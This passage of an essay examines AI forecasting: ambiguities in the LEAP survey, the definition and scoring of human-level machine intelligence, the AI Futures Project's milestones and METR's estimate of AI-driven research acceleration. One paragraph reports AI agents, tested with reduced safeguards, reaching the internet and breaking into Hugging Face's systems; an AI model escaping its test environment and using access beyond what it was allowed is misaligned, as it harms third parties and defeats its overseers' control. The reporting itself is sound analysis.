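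The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a probability r. They expect a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it anyway if it isn't. The share they should expect on average is

s = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If s is 23%, then r could be almost anything, depending on how well the respondent thinks the panel will judge:

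| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

In the first row, the panel is unanimous and always right, so the reported figure equals the probability. In the other rows, people with very different expectations of AI give identical answers.

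Even the formula assumes that respondents gave an average. An average is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, which titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, someone with the beliefs in the second row should answer 20%, because that is by far the more likely outcome. Few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long questionnaire.

Many respondents may not have noticed what the question was asking, since it came with three and a half pages of scenarios. A footnote in the report described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If these versions could be mixed up in the report, respondents could mix them up too, and at least one, an experienced forecaster, said he had. It is therefore unclear whether the 23% averages vote shares, probabilities, or both.

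By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the survey question but can't show how respondents understood that question. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design by arguing that a vote can be scored, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. That is fair, since this was one of 18 questions, but it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

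Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly in their study of AI's economic effects. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The corresponding LEAP figure is 72%, but it comes from AI experts predicting votes. Because the respondents and the question both differ, comparing the two figures can't isolate the effect of the question.

Their study also shows that forecasters can expect a large advance in AI capability without expecting a comparable fall in employment. Economists who assumed the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, still expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62% at the time of the survey.

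## Whether the milestone is worth forecasting, and how it could be scored

A government that waited for HLMI before preparing for advanced AI would probably prepare too late. HLMI requires machines to master every task, and AI could transform the economy or cause a catastrophe before they do. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results argued that AI could kill everyone without anybody "ever getting to observe HLMI or FAOL first", and that progress towards either is therefore weak evidence of how close the danger is.

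AI could become dangerous before HLMI arrives, because the danger may depend on only some of the tasks HLMI requires. If machines can do everything a hacker does by 2030 but can't tune an organ until 2060, they will be able to attack computer networks thirty years before HLMI.

Forecasts of HLMI can still be evidence about when dangerous abilities will arrive, because one advance often improves machines at many tasks. Whatever led researchers to move their HLMI date thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023 probably also brought dangerous abilities closer.

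### Far ahead at some work, behind at other work

The objection is persuasive because AI's abilities are so uneven. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review of the field, calls them "spiky". In mathematics, AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 94% by September 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Robots are much further behind. One from the company Skild, which learns unfamiliar tasks from video demonstrations, scored 66% on the company's own measure of success (Benaich, 2026). That is impressive for a robot but below the standard expected of an electrician.

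The unevenness also makes it harder to say what machines "can accomplish". Benaich found one of Anthropic's Claude models worse than its predecessor, and the next one good again. In a coding study, different tools and feedback raised the same model's success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%, so a task that machines fail today may need only a better set-up.

AI systems far short of HLMI have already caused serious harm. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, AI agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Benaich, they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private repositories. This was far from a catastrophe, but it didn't require skill in unrelated tasks such as surgery, as HLMI would.

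There is less evidence so far that the economy will be transformed before HLMI. Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected.

### Milestones tied to consequences

The main alternative is to forecast abilities that would have large consequences of their own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress in everything else. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones:

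| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research and development, with "research taste" that matches the top human researcher's |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional |

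"Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. None of the four milestones requires physical work, and the first two concern a single industry.

In August 2026, the group's members still disagreed by more than two years about when the Automated Coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also put a 10% chance on a date after October 2070.

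One of their methods extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. All three inputs are uncertain, but each is an estimate about work that AI companies are doing now. HLMI respondents have no comparable quantity to extrapolate.

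### METR's estimate and the November forecast

Less than three months later, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

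The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

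Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance below 4% of so large an effect by November.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. It is also unclear how far the result applies to complex work without clear right answers. Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased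 models make a lasting acceleration the better explanation.

Even if METR is right about the pace, predicting a date requires further assumptions. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. That result depends on runs they had considered very unlikely in August, and they could not determine why the model had been wrong. The simple extrapolations are better evidence for a date in 2027, although several use Anthropic's data about itself.

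### From automated research to every task

Someone can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect HLMI decades later. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to surpass people at one kind of work, which can be done on a computer. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, such as wiring houses and washing patients, for less than people charge. Automated researchers could help to design robots for this work, but companies would still have to build and test them, and trials of a surgical robot, for example, take time even if its designer is very capable.

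Nor is it certain how fast AI would improve once it did its own research. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fizzles out until companies get more computing power. Much depends on whether each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the one before. If the first takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

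d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

If d is 6 months, ten doublings take 27 months when r is 0.8 and almost 17 years when r is 1.25. The value of r depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Benaich notes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, so there is no good record from which to estimate r.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. Most of the group's members therefore expect a fairly short delay for cognitive work. But someone who accepted all their dates for AI research could still keep an HLMI date of 2047 by choosing a higher r or expecting slower progress in robotics.

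### A choice that no company faces

The definitions of the new milestones have problems too. In the August post, an Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. A commenter on an earlier AI Futures Project post called this "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". People who disagreed about whether the milestone had arrived couldn't settle it by watching what companies did. The group acknowledged the weakness in its reply and said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

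Choosing AI over the engineers in a hypothetical is also different from replacing them. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI, AI produces 110 without the engineers, and the two together produce 300. If the company had to choose, it would keep the AI, so it has an Automated Coder by the August definition. But in practice it can keep both, and it would do so as long as the extra 190 units were worth more than the engineers' pay. The 2025 definition, in which AI replaces the entire coding staff, would not be met until the engineers added almost nothing to what the AI produced alone.

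The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher has the same gap. In November, Lifland and colleagues described it as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Human researchers could still be useful at that point, whereas the 2025 definition requires all of them to be obsolete.

Even the people who wrote the definitions interpret them differently. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo each estimated the length of task, in human working time, that an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo's median was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. They differed partly over how reliable the AI had to be and how to count the time when many people work on a task in parallel. Switching from one estimate to the other moved the forecast by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. This is much less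 than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but it comes from two colleagues who had discussed the milestone at length.

TED-AI's threshold of "virtually all" cognitive tasks is vaguer than HLMI's "every task", which has an exact meaning even if few respondents take it literally. Another commenter complained that "virtually all" is useless without a number, and compared it to a spaceship going "almost" at the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%.

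A company can declare a milestone met before anyone has measured it, even when the milestone is a numerical pace rather than a hypothetical choice. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had just written that it "may imminently meet" it. Under the policy, the company can either observe the doubling or expect it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectation.

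### What HLMI has in its favour

The date of HLMI is an upper limit on the dates of many weaker milestones. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 has to give machines at least that chance of doing an AI researcher's work by then, but a forecast for AI research puts no such limit on HLMI. The limit depends on which workers the machines are compared with, since machines could surpass typical researchers without matching the best one. The limit also isn't much help to someone who needs to know whether the weaker milestone will come in 2027 or 2040.

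A second advantage is that HLMI doesn't depend on a theory about which ability matters most. The Automated Coder is important if faster coding leads to faster research and then to much more capable AI. If a shortage of computing power prevented this, an Automated Coder would matter mainly to software engineers. HLMI would matter under any theory, because people would no longer be both better and cheaper at any kind of work, except where being human is itself an advantage.

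The group's forecasts have changed a lot with its theories. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled automated research, and less because of new evidence about AI. The group also changed the milestone from a "superhuman coder" to an "Automated Coder".

By contrast, the ESPAI has used nearly the same definition since 2016, so a change in its date at least reflects a change in the answers to one question. Repeating a question is useful even when the forecasts are bad, because it shows whether they are changing. Todd cites the 2024 ESPAI, in which the median date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, it was 2050. The two figures may not combine the answers in the same way, but researchers apparently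 became no more optimistic about this task less than two years before a machine did it.

These are good reasons to keep asking about HLMI, but they don't justify asking about it alone. A survey could report both when respondents expect AI research to be automated and when the same respondents expect AI to be able to do every task, which would also show how long a delay they expect between the two.

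### Questions that start from HLMI

The ESPAI also uses HLMI as the starting point for questions about what happens next. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Grace and colleagues describe such results as remarkably stable, but respondents may have counted the years from very different points.

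A respondent might expect AI to take over research in 2032, technological progress to explode in 2034, and robots to master the last manual trade in 2045. If "every task" is read literally, HLMI arrives in 2045, eleven years after the explosion. Asked how likely explosive progress is in the two years after HLMI, this respondent could answer close to 100%, because progress will be very fast by then, or close to 0%, because the acceleration will be over. Someone who reads "every task" loosely and dates HLMI to 2032 would not have this difficulty, because the explosion would come two years after HLMI.

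A related question avoids the problem. It presents the argument that "If AI systems do nearly all research and development", progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years, and asks how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance" in all three surveys. Its condition doesn't mention laundry or surgery and is close to the AI Futures Project's milestones.

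Some estimates of the risk of human extinction also assume HLMI. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how good or bad HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be, assuming that it would exist at some point. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents giving at least 10%. Three other questions were directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and referred to "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems instead of HLMI. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question.

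Part of the difference could come from disasters that happen before HLMI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity first and HLMI never arrives, and a 5% chance that it does so later if HLMI does arrive. The chance of extinction from AI is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

but a respondent who assumes that HLMI will exist should answer only 5%. The actual means were 9% for the HLMI question and 16.2% for the broadest of the direct ones, so the difference is in the right direction. It may have a simpler cause, since the HLMI question made people divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The median was 5% for both questions, which suggests that most respondents did not have early disasters in mind.

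### How anyone would know that HLMI had arrived

The ESPAI does not specify a test for HLMI, and each possible test has a serious weakness.

An exhaustive test would try machines on every task. This would be expensive, and mistakes in the testing would make it almost impossible to pass. If there were 10,000 tasks and the examiners wrongly failed a perfect machine 1% of the time, the machine would fail about 100 tasks. Even if the examiners made only one mistake in 10,000 judgements on average, a perfect machine would have just a 37% chance of passing every task. Some tasks, such as managing a forest, would also take decades to test.

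Testing a sample of tasks takes less work than testing them all, and one genuine failure is enough to show that HLMI has not arrived. But success on every sampled task would not show that it has. If machines fail at exactly one of 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 will miss that task nine times out of ten.

Existing test suites also stop being informative when machines get good at them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person roughly 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that long and METR had often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that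 capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. These difficulties arose with software tasks, which are much easier to set and mark than nursing tasks.

Market evidence could be used to score the milestone without writing tests. If machines were better and cheaper at everything, firms would probably stop paying people for work in which being human is no advantage. But market evidence measures adoption, which respondents are told to ignore and which could lag behind feasibility by many years. It can also suggest that the milestone has been reached when it hasn't, if firms replace people with machines that do slightly worse work for much less money.

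It isn't clear which market figure to watch either. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. But spending depends on price as well as usefulness. Benaich cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 47% each quarter, or roughly thirteenfold a year, so a company could get more work from AI while spending less on it. The AI Futures Project has extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which in late 2025 was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but the group admits that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

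The Forecasting Research Institute settles the question by a vote of LEAP panelists, which at least guarantees an answer. Informed voters can weigh evidence that no single test covers, but they may disagree about what the question's words mean. The question runs until 2100, when few of the original forecasters will be there to vote, so the result could depend on how the institute chooses their successors.

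If the same four methods were applied to HLMI, they would often disagree:

| Situation | Correct verdict on HLMI | Exhaustive test without errors | Random sample of 1,000 tasks | Market evidence | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do 9,999 of 10,000 tasks | No | No | Yes, nine times in ten | Probably yes, after a delay | Probably yes |
| Machines can do every task, but few firms use them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
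| Machines do every task slightly worse, at a hundredth of the cost | No | No | No | Probably yes, after a delay | Uncertain |

The best practical arrangement would probably be a panel that had to consider results on a large sample of tasks, chosen by someone other than the AI companies. The panel would still accept the machines in the first row, but requiring success on the last task in 10,000 might delay the verdict by decades for very little benefit.

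### Scoring a 10% chance

Even a perfect test for HLMI would tell us little about whether the forecasts were good. The 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. Either outcome would be consistent with that forecast, because it implies a 90% chance that HLMI won't arrive by then, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

One forecaster might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by a given date, and another 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. It would take 32 independent forecasts like this, all with the same outcome, to favour the second by 20 to 1. An arrival would favour the first by 10 to 1, but both think it unlikely.

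The 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and machines plainly couldn't do every task by the end of that year. That should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the survey, since its forecast implied a 90% chance of this outcome. The later points on the curve aren't independent tests, because they concern the same event. Nobody can score the 50% date for another two decades unless HLMI arrives first.

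Narrower forecasts can be scored sooner. Todd compared 18 months of predictions about benchmarks, revenue and similar quantities with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. The ESPAI's forecasts for 39 tasks can be checked in a similar way, and machines have already done some of the tasks earlier than predicted. A poor record on single tasks is a reason to distrust the same people's HLMI dates, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

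### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report ends each year with predictions it describes as "written to be graded". Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. One of the nine open forecasts in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) consists only of the words "AGI 2027", with no definition, probability or test.

Another forecast on the same list is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research "on equal time and compute, setting its agenda". This is close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it replaces the hypothetical firing of staff with a contest that a lab could hold. The contest would produce a result, though people might still argue about which humans should have led the other team.

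In 2025, the report predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on how significant they were, so the prediction received a grade of "partial". The forecast "AGI 2027" is vaguer and leaves even more to the grader's judgment. An AI product that outperformed top professionals at all office work, at four times their cost, could satisfy LEAP's definition of AGI. It would fail the ESPAI's definition of HLMI, both because it costs more than human workers and because it can't do physical work such as wiring a house.
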